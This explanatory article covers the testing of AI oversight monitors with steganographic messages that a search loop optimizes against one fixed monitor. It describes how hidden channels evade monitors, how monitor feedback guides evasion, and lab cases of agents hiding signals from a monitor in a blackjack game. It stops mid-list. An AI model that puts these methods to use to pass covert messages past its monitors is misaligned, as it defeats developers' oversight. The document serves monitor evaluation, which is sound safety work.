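# Testing AI monitors with hidden messages optimized against a fixed monitor

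## Hidden messages, monitors and the need for test messages

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content so that observers do not notice it. Encryption, by contrast, makes a message unreadable but does not hide its existence. Steganography dates back to the ancient world. It has become a concern in AI safety because AI systems now write to one another and write out their reasoning, and developers rely on software to check this text for signs of misbehavior. An AI system that could hide messages in its text could get them past that software.

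Researchers want to know in advance whether their monitors would catch hidden messages. To find out, they need test messages, but good ones are hard to get because the AI systems that worry them most do not exist yet. One way to get them is to have a program try ways of hiding a message until it finds one that a particular monitor misses. It is an open question how useful the resulting messages are as tests.

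### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, described the problem with a story. Two accomplices in separate prison cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter. In Böhme's (2010) retelling in *Advanced Statistical Steganalysis*, the warden will put both in solitary confinement if he finds an escape plan, or any scrambled text that he suspects contains one. Encryption therefore doesn't help the prisoners, who need to hide the plan in letters that seem innocent.

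*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) traces the idea to work on verifying a ban on nuclear tests, where one party lets coded messages pass on condition that it can decode each one and check that nothing else is inside. Suppose that every message has two valid coded forms that decode to the same text. The inspecting party finds exactly the text it expected, whichever form arrives, but a receiver who knows about the two forms learns one extra bit from which one the sender picked. That bit is not in the decoded text but in the choice of form, which the inspector had no reason to look at. Ordinary language constantly offers such choices, since there are usually many ways to say the same thing.

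### From prisoners to AI systems

The story applies to AI systems with little change. The sender is an AI system that produces text, and the receiver is another system, or the same one reading its own notes later. The warden is a monitor, which is any program or model that inspects content and judges whether it hides something. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) defines these roles for language models. The monitor is often an AI system too. Developers typically have one AI system review another's actions and the text in which it plans them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models.

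An experiment at the University of Oxford closely resembles this story. According to Clubic's *Ces IA ont inventé un code secret pour tricher au blackjack*, a French press report, two AI agents played blackjack as partners, with one tracking the cards and the other placing the bets. Before each session they could talk in private and agree on a code. An AI monitor then read everything they said over the next eight hands and mistook their signals for small talk. The researchers had told the agents to cooperate in secret, so the experiment is evidence that AI systems can do this, but it is little evidence of whether they would do it unprompted.

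### Terms and measures

A cover is the ordinary text or image in which a sender hides a message. The word also refers to content with nothing hidden in it. The payload is the amount of hidden information, measured in bits per word of text, or in bits per pixel or per coefficient of an image (coefficients are the numbers that a compressed image file stores). An encoding scheme is the rule for hiding the payload and recovering it. As Böhme notes, longer messages require more changes to the cover and are easier to detect. Comparing two schemes at different payloads can therefore mislead.

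A monitor can make two kinds of mistake. Its miss rate is the share of hidden messages that it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean content that it flags. Most monitors compute some score for how suspicious a text is and flag everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold cuts the misses and adds false alarms. To get a single number out of this, image researchers use the detection error, P_E, which *CIS-Net* (2019), a paper on finding hidden messages in images, defines in this way:

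P_E = the minimum, over all thresholds, of ½ × (miss rate + false-alarm rate)

Take an invented monitor and give it 100 texts that hide a message and 100 clean ones.

| Threshold | Hidden messages missed | Clean texts flagged | Half the sum of the rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 50 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 0.27 |
| Middle | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.15 |
| Low | 5 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.20 |

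If these are the only thresholds available, P_E is 0.15. A perfect monitor scores 0, and a monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5. A monitor that flags everything also scores 0.5, because it misses nothing but raises a false alarm on every clean text.

P_E gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, so it equals the overall share of wrong judgments when covers and hidden messages are equally common. *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography* (2018) explicitly assumes that they are. In real traffic, hidden messages are much rarer. If 100 messages in a million hid something, the monitor in the table, at its middle threshold, would catch 80 of them and wrongly flag nearly 100,000 that hid nothing.

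P_E is also calculated using the best threshold for the results, chosen after seeing them, while the operators of a monitor in use choose its threshold beforehand. If the monitor flags every score above 7, all the hidden messages score 6, and no clean text scores above 3, then the miss rate is 100 percent. P_E is still 0, because a threshold of 5 would separate the two groups perfectly. A search that only has to get under one threshold may produce messages like these.

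### Why researchers need stand-ins

To measure a miss rate, a researcher needs a set of messages that are known to hide something. Nobody can collect such messages from future AI systems, and there are few known examples from present ones. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, write that nobody has yet observed a production model doing steganographic reasoning, which means working through one problem in text that appears to be about another. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody would notice hidden reasoning that worked well.

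AI systems can form covert channels in the laboratory. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents no code and used a monitor to screen every message. The best pairs still learned to pass one of four secret values through routine work messages with 98.8 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 25 percent.

These channels come from today's models, though, and a monitor's record on today's models may not hold for later ones. Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, presents an AISI study that drew on interviews with 25 experts and concluded that present oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode, such as reasoning in text that people can read. Even now, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

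Measuring the false-alarm rate requires a collection of clean text. Anwar and colleagues argue that this requirement is circular for the reasoning of AI systems, because assembling the collection requires already knowing which texts hide something. Normal reasoning also varies a lot between models, so a sample from one model may be a poor guide to another. In practice, researchers take text from a model they have given no reason to hide anything and assume it is clean.

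Researchers use stand-ins for the hidden messages. A stand-in is a test message that takes the place of a future AI channel, on the assumption that monitors do about as well on both. The test's usefulness depends on that assumption, which nobody can check directly until the future channel exists.

### Hand-designed schemes

The usual stand-in comes from a hand-designed scheme. A person thinks of a way to hide bits in text, writes a program or a set of instructions that applies it, and runs the monitor on the results. *NEST* (2026), for instance, tests models on two families of such schemes. The advantages of this method are that the researcher knows the exact payload, can produce thousands of examples, and knows for certain which texts hide something.

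Schulz and colleagues assembled a fairly typical collection of hiding schemes to study how easily models learn to hide information. Six of the schemes alter the surface form of a text, and one uses the arbitrary choices in the answer to a packing puzzle. Their monitor, GPT-5-mini, rates each text from 1 to 10 for suspiciousness, and a text rated 3 or less counts as covert. They wanted schemes that a program could apply to existing text, which gave them reliable training examples. They point out that this requirement ruled out any scheme that rewords the answer. They therefore excluded a whole class of schemes for convenience, before the monitor had rated any text.

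The deeper weakness is that a hand-designed test set contains only what people thought of. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence of how much that leaves out. They gave three language models private messages to hide, with six encoding rules, and collected 7,200 texts. A checking program then tried to reconstruct each message from the text. In 706 texts, about one in ten, the message was in patterns that the instructions had never specified and the first version of the checker had missed. Under one rule, Gemini 3.5 Flash could read its own message back in 331 of 400 texts, although the first checker had found no encoding of the expected kind in any of them.

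Tailor and colleagues found some of the extra patterns by reading the texts, and they call those findings exploratory. One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote 675 of the 706 texts. Coincidence is unlikely, though, because the same procedures found nothing in 1,500 texts that the researchers had paired with unrelated messages. The checker was also not a monitor in the sense used here, because it looked for a particular message and did not judge whether a text was suspicious. If anything, this strengthens the point, because the checker had the hidden message, which no real monitor would have, and still looked in the wrong places. The texts also came from small models that were following instructions and were given no reason to be inventive.

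A search loop is one way to find encoding schemes that the designer might not think of. It proposes schemes, scores them with a monitor, and keeps and revises the best. The monitor is usually fixed, meaning that its parameters, instructions and threshold stay the same throughout the search. An optimized message is one that uses a scheme the loop selected.

### Two questions about optimized messages

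An optimized message is, by construction, hard for the monitor in the loop, but it may not be hard for monitors in general. The loop may have overfitted to a quirk of that one monitor, in which case the difficulty disappears when a different monitor is used.

Detectors can disagree about the same scheme. *STEALTH* (2026), which proposes a new way to hide messages in AI-written text, includes a deliberately crude scheme with known statistical flaws to check that the detectors work. On 200 texts of each class, one detector caught the crude scheme in text from two of three language models, a second caught it in text from one, and two more never caught it. A researcher who used only one of the last two might have called the scheme undetectable.

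Optimized messages may also differ from those AI systems would produce. An optimization loop searches for whatever gets past a monitor. An AI system that formed a covert channel would be limited by what it can encode reliably, what its partner can decode, and what its training has made natural for it to write.

A scheme can be hard for monitors in general to detect yet unlikely to arise in an AI system, and the reverse is also possible. The main scheme in *STEALTH* has a proof of security against every efficient warden, meaning every monitor with a realistic amount of computing power, so it is about as hard to detect in general as a scheme can be. But people designed it. The software normally picks each next word using random numbers, and the scheme replaces these with numbers that depend on a secret key. An AI system that only writes text does not ordinarily control those numbers, and there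 is no sign that one would arrive at such a scheme by itself. The scheme is also not a very informative test, because good and bad monitors should both fail it.

For the reverse case, Schulz and colleagues cite an experiment by Skaf and colleagues (2025), who trained models against monitors that searched the models' reasoning for particular words. The models learned to avoid those words, but their reasoning stayed fully legible. Here AI systems did produce the behavior, under a kind of pressure that could arise in ordinary training. But it defeats only a monitor that matches words, because anyone who read the text for its meaning would see what the model was doing.

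A high miss rate on the monitor used in the search does not show whether other monitors would also miss the messages, or whether the messages resemble those AI systems would develop on their own. The first question is about transfer, which researchers can measure with a held-out monitor, which played no part in the search, or a retrained monitor, which has learned from examples of the optimized messages. To answer the second, they have to compare optimized messages with the channels that AI systems form without being given a scheme.

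## How a search loop produces messages that a monitor misses

The goal of a search loop is a high miss rate on the monitor under test. The search also needs limits to rule out ways of reaching that goal that would be useless to two AI systems trying to communicate, such as sending messages with nothing hidden in them.

### The task as constrained optimization

Let s be the monitor's suspicion score for a text and t the threshold above which it flags the text. Before the search, the researcher sets t so that the monitor flags only a small share of clean texts, say 5 percent. The search then looks for an encoding scheme e that solves this problem:

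Maximize the miss rate of e, which is the probability that s ≤ t for a text made with e, subject to three limits:

- the payload of e is at least b bits per word
- the receiver decodes a message correctly with probability at least d
- the covers are ordinary texts of the kind the researcher used to set t

The researcher chooses b and d.

A monitor that flags nothing misses every hidden message, so a test also has to take the false-alarm rate into account. Schulz and colleagues checked their monitor on both clean answers and answers with obvious insertions. It rated 94 to 99 percent of the clean answers in their datasets at 3 or below, the highest rating at which they counted text as covert. It gave ratings that low to at most 4 percent of answers with an obvious insertion, or 15 percent for the mildest kind. The monitor's instructions matter as much as its threshold. In one experiment, the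 researchers told the same model to look only for signs of one particular calculation, and it passed 94 percent of answers that had stray digits openly placed in front of them.

The search sets a minimum payload because smaller payloads are easier to hide, and it requires decoding because a text that the receiver cannot read is not a message. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) states that a useful scheme must be both secure and correct, where correct means that the receiver has only a negligible chance of failing to recover the message. A search can accept a lower success rate, such as 95 percent, because a sender can repeat the message.

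Some loops combine decoding and suspicion in a single score, which is riskier. In one set of training runs, Schulz and colleagues used a reward that was, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting,

a × (1 − 0.9 × (s − 1) / 9)

where a is the share of hidden values that the receiver decodes correctly and s is the monitor's rating from 1 to 10. A perfectly decoded text with a rating of 6 earns 0.5. If each hidden value is either 0 or 1, a text with a rating of 1 and no hidden content also earns 0.5, because the receiver guesses right half the time. A firm minimum for decoding would throw the second text out.

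The limit on covers is needed because some covers make hiding much easier than others. Schulz and colleagues trained one model to carry out a hidden calculation inside answers to math questions, and after 760 steps the receiver could decode only 69 percent of the hidden values. When the covers were attempts at a packing puzzle, which involve many arbitrary choices, decoding reached 100 percent within about twenty steps. A search that could choose its own covers might settle on ones as easy as the packing puzzle and never improve its encoding.

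*CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography* sets up a similar problem for single images, but makes fooling the detector a constraint instead of the objective. The receiver must also be able to extract exactly k bits. Within these constraints, the method minimizes the share of the image that it adjusts in response to the detector. The researchers worried that adjusting the whole image would tailor it too closely to one detector and make it easier for other detectors to catch.

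### One round of the loop

The general pattern comes from program search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that keeps a population of computer programs, has a language model rewrite some of the better ones, scores the results and builds the next generation from the highest scorers. In a search for hidden messages, the population consists of encoding schemes. One round goes like this:

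1. The proposer, which is the part of the loop that suggests changes, produces some candidate schemes. In the first round it may start from a hand-designed scheme.
2. A program draws new random payloads, and the sender hides them in covers with each candidate scheme. If the payloads were always the same, a scheme could succeed by having the answers built in.
3. A receiver tries to decode each text. It should have only what a real receiver would have. When models devised their own schemes for Schulz and colleagues, the decoder was a fresh copy of the model that saw the finished text and the description of the scheme, and nothing else from the sender.
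4. The monitor scores each text without seeing the scheme, and the program works out the miss rate.
5. The loop discards schemes that break one of the limits and ranks the others.
6. The proposer receives some of the surviving schemes with their results and revises them.
7. The loop stops after a set number of rounds, when a scheme reaches a target, or when several rounds bring no improvement.

A search that always revises its highest-scoring program can get stuck, because the best program may be reachable only through one that scores lower for now. Wu and Wang (2025), in *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models*, address this by choosing partly at random which program to revise. Their loop groups programs by score and picks a group with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where a larger T makes the choice more random. The score is the detection error, P_E.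 T starts at 0.1, which makes a group with a P_E of 0.30 about 1.6 times as likely to be picked as one with 0.25. T falls as the search goes on, so the loop increasingly favors the highest-scoring groups.

### Proposers and the feedback they need

Proposers differ mainly in what they need to get back from the monitor.

| Feedback | What the proposer receives | Who can use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
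| Gradient | The effect on the score of a small change to each part of the input | Gradient methods |
| Score | One number per text | Evolutionary methods, language models |
| Verdict | Flagged or not flagged | The same, with more queries |
| Written explanation | The monitor's stated reasons | Language models |

A gradient method is efficient because one calculation covers every pixel of an image, but it needs access to the monitor's internal parameters. It also suits images better than text because it relies on small changes, which pixels allow and words don't. *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography* points out that altering a finished image in the direction of the gradient may destroy the message inside. Its method therefore hides the message and evades the detector in the same step, using the gradient to influence which changes the embedding program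 favors as it writes the message. The method first embeds the message without the gradient, then applies the gradient to an additional tenth of the image at a time until the detector passes the result. If that never happens, it outputs a conventionally made image.

Evolutionary methods make random changes and keep the ones that help, so they can work without access to the monitor's internals. *Genetic Algorithm to Make Persistent Security and Quality of Image in Steganography* (2012), an early example, hid data in color images and then searched for adjustments that would protect the data against one fixed statistical test. Most random changes are useless, but the monitor still has to score each one.

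A language model can revise a scheme written in words or code, and it can use criticism. In the experiments by Schulz and colleagues, the monitor wrote one to three sentences of explanation before each rating, but only the rating went into the reward. A score shows only that a scheme has a flaw, while an explanation may identify the flaw for the proposer. But a language model's explanation may be wrong about what drove its rating. A proposer with detailed criticism from one monitor may also fix little beyond what that monitor objects to.

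Verdicts are the least informative kind of feedback an attacker can get from a monitor. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) notes that each verdict carries less information than a score, so the attacker needs many more queries. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a paper on fooling image classifiers, argues that attacks using only the final decision are still the most relevant to real applications, because outsiders can rarely see a classifier's scores. It also lists attacks that use no feedback from the target, in which the attacker builds a substitute model, finds inputs that fool it, and relies on those inputs fooling the target too.

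A loop that rates whole schemes loses less from seeing only the monitor's verdicts, because the verdicts on 200 texts add up to a miss rate. But miss rates can't separate schemes at the extremes. If the monitor flags all 200 texts from each of two schemes, both have a miss rate of zero, even if one scheme's texts scored just above the threshold every time. The search then has no basis for preferring either scheme. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) warns that without a smoothly graded score, program search tends either to stagnate or to exploit loopholes in the scoring. Researchers who test their own monitor can normally avoid this problem by using its scores. An AI system in deployment would probably get much poorer feedback, or none.

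### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a search loop has narrowed its candidates to four schemes. Each hides one of sixteen possible values, or 4 bits, in texts of equal length. The monitor flags 5 percent of clean texts, and the researcher requires the receiver to decode at least 90 percent of the messages.

| Scheme | Messages decoded | Messages missed by the monitor | Meets the decoding limit |
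| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 99% | 22% | Yes |
| B | 96% | 61% | Yes |
| C | 71% | 78% | No |
| D | 7% | 95% | No |

The loop should keep scheme B, even though scheme D has the highest miss rate. D conveys almost nothing, because its receiver does little better than guessing, which would be right one time in sixteen, or about 6 percent. The monitor passes 95 percent of D's texts, the same rate as for clean texts, which is what one would expect if D's texts were in effect clean.

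Scheme C would have won with a decoding limit of 70 percent. The two percentages also don't show how many messages were both missed by the monitor and decoded by the receiver. That share could be anywhere from 49 to 71 percent for C, and must be between 57 and 61 percent for B. Counting these messages directly is better than working from the two separate rates.

When Schulz and colleagues let a model design its own scheme for hidden calculations, the result was very like scheme D. The monitor rated the texts 1.1 out of 10 on average, about the same as clean text. The receiver decoded 54 to 59 percent of the values, where guessing would give 50. An average this close to chance can still conceal a small working channel. If the first of ten values always decodes and the other nine are guesses, the average is 55 percent. In a related run with a scheme supplied by the researchers, the receiver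 decoded the first value reliably, but its accuracy on the later ones fell to chance.

A scheme that works in the laboratory can also fail when the receiver's setup differs from the sender's. *STEALTH* tests Discop, an earlier scheme with a proof of security. The receiver decoded every message when it repeated the sender's computation exactly on the same type of hardware. It decoded none on a different graphics processor, and at most 1.5 percent on the same hardware when it processed the text in one pass instead of word by word. These changes to the receiver don't alter the texts, so the messages would be just as hard for a monitor to detect in every case. The check on decoding therefore has to use fresh random payloads and a receiver set up as a real one would be, and compare the result with guessing.

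### A smaller payload or a lucky score

Scheme D is an empty win, a high score that does not reflect a better way of hiding messages. A scheme can pass the decoding check and still be an empty win. Other kinds of program search have the same problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with AlphaEvolve, calls it "meaningless progress" and mentions programs that got a high score by returning a type of output that the scoring function was not designed to handle. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) notes that a score can also appear perfect because the test cases are weak.

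A search loop can produce messages that a monitor misses by reducing the payload, the amount of data hidden in each message. *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography* gives detection results for a standard hand-designed scheme at different payloads. At 0.5 bits per nonzero coefficient, the average of the detector's miss and false-alarm rates was 13 percent. At 0.1 bits, it was 43 percent for the same scheme, not far from the 50 percent expected from guessing. A search that could lower the payload would quickly find messages that evade the monitor by doing so.

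The researcher should keep the payload fixed during the search, as Wu and Wang did at 0.4 bits per pixel. They then tested the final candidates at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 bits per pixel, and accepted a scheme only if it beat its starting point at all four. For text, the researcher also has to track the length of the cover text. If a scheme hides 20 bits in 100 words and a revised version hides 20 bits in 1,000, the payload per word has fallen to a tenth even though the number of hidden bits is the same.

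A scheme can also score well by luck. A language model used as a monitor may rate the same text differently from one run to the next, and the score also depends on how many easy or hard messages happen to be in the sample. If a scheme's true miss rate is 40 percent and the loop tests it on 50 messages, the measured rate will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. A loop that tries many schemes and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to pick one whose measured miss rate is higher than its true rate.

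To expose this, the researcher scores the finalists again on new payloads and covers and reports only the second result. Reducing noise during the search also helps. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a search for better monitors instead of better hidden messages, in which AlphaEvolve generated about 2,500 designs for probes, which are monitors that read a model's internal activity. The researchers ran each evaluation with several random seeds to reduce the variance. They also usually looked at measures that the search had not optimized and worked out why these lagged behind the optimized ones.

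Scoring again with the same monitor removes luck but does not reveal overfitting, because the monitor's quirks are the same the second time.

### Cover-source mismatch

The remaining empty win comes from a change of covers. A search may move toward unusual text that the monitor handles badly even when nothing is hidden in it. Image researchers call the underlying problem cover-source mismatch, meaning that the monitor is used on covers from a different source than the ones used to train or adjust it. For images, the source includes the camera, its settings and all later processing. For text, it would presumably include the model that wrote it, the task and the style.

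*Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis* (Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne, 2024) reviews 102 papers on the subject. The researchers explain that hiding a message usually changes an image's statistics much less than switching to another image source does. A detector that has learned to spot the small change can therefore fail badly when the source changes. In one experiment they cite, using different cameras raised a detector's error rate from 15 percent to the level of random guessing.

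Many of these errors are false alarms on clean images. These can help the sender, because an operator who gets too many false alarms will raise the threshold, and then more hidden messages get through. Mallet and colleagues describe a game in which the sender picks covers for this reason. A mismatch is therefore a real weakness that an AI system might exploit, although doing so does not improve the encoding.

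The review offers a way to separate the effects, with a made-up example of two sources, X and Y. The numbers are error rates.

| Detector trained on | Tested on X | Tested on Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Y | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Suppose a search loop works against a detector trained on covers of type X. When the search switches to covers of type Y, the detector's error rate rises from 0.20 to 0.38. Most of this increase occurs because messages are harder to find in Y. Even a detector trained on Y has an error rate of 0.35 there, which accounts for 0.15 of the increase. The other 0.03 is what Mallet and colleagues call the regret, the extra error from training on the wrong source. The encoding scheme stays the same, so it contributes nothing to the increase.

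Calculating the regret means training a second detector, which is not always practical. Two simpler checks need only the fixed monitor. The researcher can run it on clean texts of the new kind, written by the same model for the same task, and see whether the false-alarm rate is still 5 percent. The researcher can also apply the old scheme to the new covers at the same payload. If the monitor now misses the old scheme about as often as the new one, the new covers explain the gain.

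These checks matter because a detector can also do worse when the encoding is unfamiliar, which Mallet and colleagues treat as a separate kind of mismatch. The search is supposed to find this effect, and the researcher can only see it if the covers stay the same.

An experiment by Anwar and colleagues shows a similar effect in text. They trained a language model to make decisions from ordinary loan application summaries, which were short and bulleted. It was right 68.2 percent of the time on these summaries, but only 47.8 percent of the time on summaries with hidden information, which were also long and full of hedges. When the model rewrote each summary in its own style before deciding, accuracy rose to 65.2 percent, so most of the drop had come from the unfamiliar style.

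## What theory predicts about messages selected against one monitor

Testing with fresh payloads, a fixed payload size and matched covers rules out schemes that only appear to beat the monitor. Statistics can partly predict whether the schemes that do beat it would also beat other monitors, before anyone runs a second one.

### What "undetectable" means

The standard definition dates from 1998. Cachin (2000), in a revised version of *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the monitor's task as a choice between two explanations of a text. Either it is an ordinary cover, from a distribution P_C, or it hides a message and comes from a distribution P_S. A scheme is ε-secure if

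D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) × log₂( P_C(x) / P_S(x) ) ≤ ε

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. The quantity on the left is the relative entropy, in bits. It is 0 only when the two distributions are identical, and Cachin then calls the scheme perfectly secure.

This definition covers every monitor because a monitor computes its verdict from the text, and no computation on the text can increase the relative entropy. Cachin uses this to derive a limit on how well any monitor can do, however much computing power it has. A monitor that never raises a false alarm must miss at least a share 2^(−ε) of the hidden messages, which is 93 percent for ε = 0.1. If the monitor may flag 5 percent of clean texts, it must still miss at least 83 percent of the hidden messages, compared with 95 percent for guessing. But over 100 independent messages, the relative entropy adds up to 10 bits, and the minimum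 miss rate without false alarms falls to about one in a thousand.

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) defines security only against monitors with limited computing power. The warden first draws as many ordinary texts as it likes. It then submits messages of its choice to a source that either hides them or ignores them and returns ordinary text of the same length, and it must work out which kind of source it has. Its advantage is the difference in how often it answers "hidden" in the two cases. The insecurity of the scheme is the largest advantage that any warden can reach within a given amount of time and number of queries.

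Hopper and colleagues proved in 2002 that secure schemes exist if one-way functions do. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist. A later journal version by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford adds that secure schemes require both one-way functions and the ability to sample ordinary texts. The 2002 proof assumes that the sender can sample perfectly, including by going back and drawing again from the same point. The researchers warn that a human sender may be unable to do this and that a real warden would exploit the weakness. A language model comes closer to meeting the assumption, since software can restart it from the same point any number of times.

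Getting past one fixed monitor is a much weaker result than meeting either definition. If two sets of texts are nearly identical, every monitor will give nearly identical verdicts on them, but a single monitor can also give nearly identical verdicts on sets that differ in ways it doesn't check. For example, suppose that every text made with some scheme contains a word that clean text never contains. A monitor that looks only at punctuation may miss all of these texts, while one that looks for the word will catch them all with no false alarms.

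Both definitions also assume a well-informed monitor. In *Kerckhoffs in Prison* (2024), Beneš and Böhme classify monitors by what they know of the sender's choices, including the source of the covers, the encoding scheme and the secret key. Cachin's monitor knows the exact distributions of covers and of hidden messages, so it in effect knows the source and the scheme but not the key. A fixed monitor in a search loop has typically never seen a text made with the new scheme. Retraining it on examples brings it closer to the monitor in the definitions. A scheme could therefore be hard for every existing monitor to detect but easy for one trained on examples of it.

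### Perfectly secure schemes as a ceiling

When a scheme is perfectly secure, any monitor that sees only the text flags the same share of hidden messages as of clean texts, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate add to 1, and P_E is 0.5. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) states that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, which is a way of pairing random messages with texts that leaves the overall distribution of texts unchanged. Such schemes can carry real payloads, and Wang and Moulin's *Perfectly Secure Steganography* derives formulas for how much they can carry.

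Messages of this kind therefore cannot be used to rank monitors, and comparing miss rates alone would be misleading. A monitor that flags 20 percent of all text would miss 80 percent of the messages, and one that flags 5 percent would miss 95 percent. The first would look better only because it raises more false alarms.

The ceiling also helps interpret search results. A search can push the second monitor's miss rate above 95 percent, say to 99, by producing texts that the monitor rates as less suspicious than ordinary ones. Those texts differ from the covers, so another monitor could in principle catch them.

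A system in *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* (2026) gets fairly close to the ceiling. It adds a few trained layers to a language model and hides about 1.8 bits per token (a word or part of a word). A classifier that used features of the text scored text with a hidden message above clean text about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But a second classifier, which was given all the numbers the model uses to pick each next token, separated the two perfectly. The ceiling applies only to monitors that have just the text, and developers who run the model often have access to more.

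Developers can also measure how a message changes the receiver's performance. Anwar and colleagues propose comparing the receiver with a "sentinel", a trusted system of similar ability that does not know the encoding scheme. If a message raises the receiver's accuracy on some task by 20 percentage points and the sentinel's by only 5, the 15-point gap suggests that the message contains something only the receiver can use. This could work even for a perfectly secure scheme, as long as the receiver uses what it learns in a task the developers can score.

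### A model of selection

Optimized messages usually fall somewhere between the trivial and the perfectly secure. A simple model shows what to expect from them. Take a large pool of encoding schemes with the same payload, and measure how well each one evades monitor A, in standard deviations above the average for the pool. Suppose that this score is the sum of three independent parts:

score on A = G + F + Q

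G is general difficulty, which hinders every monitor. F hinders A and related monitors, such as other models from the same developer. Q hinders only A. As an illustration, suppose the three parts are normally distributed with variances of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, for a total variance of 1.

A search that tries 1,000 schemes and keeps the best will on average end up with a score of about 3.24, which is the expected maximum of 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. To see where those 3.24 standard deviations come from, consider all the combinations of G, F and Q that add up to a given score z. The most probable combination is the one with the smallest value of

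G²/0.30 + F²/0.30 + Q²/0.40

and at this minimum each part is proportional to its variance. For normal distributions, the most probable values are also the expected ones. G and F therefore contribute 0.30z each, and Q contributes 0.40z. With z = 3.24, that is 0.97 from general difficulty, 0.97 from the shared part and 1.30 from A's own quirks.

The search did not select for another monitor's own quirks, so on average they add nothing. The average effect is therefore G plus F, or 1.94 standard deviations, on a related monitor and G alone, or 0.97, on an unrelated one.

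| Schemes tried | Best score on monitor A | Expected score on a related monitor | Expected score on an unrelated monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 0.97 |

Suppose every monitor misses 40 percent of messages made with the average scheme, and one standard deviation corresponds to 10 percentage points of miss rate. Monitor A would then miss 72 percent of messages made with the winning scheme, a related monitor 59 percent and an unrelated one 50 percent.

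So the same messages can be both badly overfitted and harder than average. Averaged over many searches, 22 of A's 32 extra points disappear on an unrelated monitor, and the other 10 reflect real difficulty. A longer search increases both averages. But in the model, about one winning scheme in six scores below average on a given unrelated monitor, so the result of a single search could easily be misleading.

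The arithmetic is an old result from animal breeding. A farmer who breeds from the cows with the highest milk yield gets daughters that are better than average but not as good as their mothers, because part of the mothers' yield was not heritable. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the same equation to language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that score best on a small test. Hu and Tang checked the equation against 600 questions not used for selection. Across nine settings, the normal version of the equation predicted what fraction of the winner's measured advantage was real, with an average error of 0.064. With a 16-question test, that fraction ranged from 1 to 51 percent.

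This supports using the equation for loops run by language models, but the error in those experiments came from the small number of test questions. The final score exceeded the held-out score by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Scoring more texts with monitor A would not reduce Q in the same way.

### Search loops are not independent draws

The model treats the 1,000 schemes as independent, but in a loop most of them are revisions of earlier ones. Revisions of the same scheme tend to share its strengths and weaknesses, so 1,000 of them offer less variety than 1,000 separate ideas. Many revisions are also worse than the version they started from. After the first round in Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4 to 39 percent of the rewrites were improvements. But a loop builds on its best schemes, and after enough rounds it can reach scores that no scheme in the original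 pool would have had.

Feedback also changes how much each component contributes to the variance in scores. Suppose that the monitor's written criticism leads the proposer to vary its schemes mostly in ways that matter only to monitor A, which doubles the variance of Q from 0.40 to 0.80. The best of 1,000 schemes now scores 3.83 on A instead of 3.24, in the original units, but its expected score on an unrelated monitor falls from 0.97 to 0.82, making it an easier test for other monitors. Criticism that points to a weakness every monitor could exploit would instead increase the variance of G and raise the expected score on an unrelated monitor.

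### When quirks have heavy tails

The assumption of normal distributions matters even more. Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution, so an extreme total usually requires several parts to be high at once. That changes if a monitor has an occasional enormous blind spot. Suppose one scheme in 500 hits a blind spot in monitor A so large that it beats every scheme that doesn't. A search through 1,000 schemes has an 86 percent chance of including at least one of these. If it does, the winner will have hit the blind spot, and its general difficulty will be close to average.

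Both outcomes are forms of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people optimize for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several versions. In regressional Goodhart, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the top-scoring option tends to deliver only part of the improvement its score implies, as in the normal model. In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches a region where the usual correlation no longer holds, as it would with a blind spot that ordinary schemes never touch.

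Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result about heavy tails. They write a measured score as V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error independent of it. Here V would be general difficulty, and X everything else that affects the score on monitor A. One of their theorems requires three things:

- V has a finite average
- X is subexponential, which roughly means that a large total of several errors usually comes from a single huge one
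- the tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t, where t is the threshold for selection

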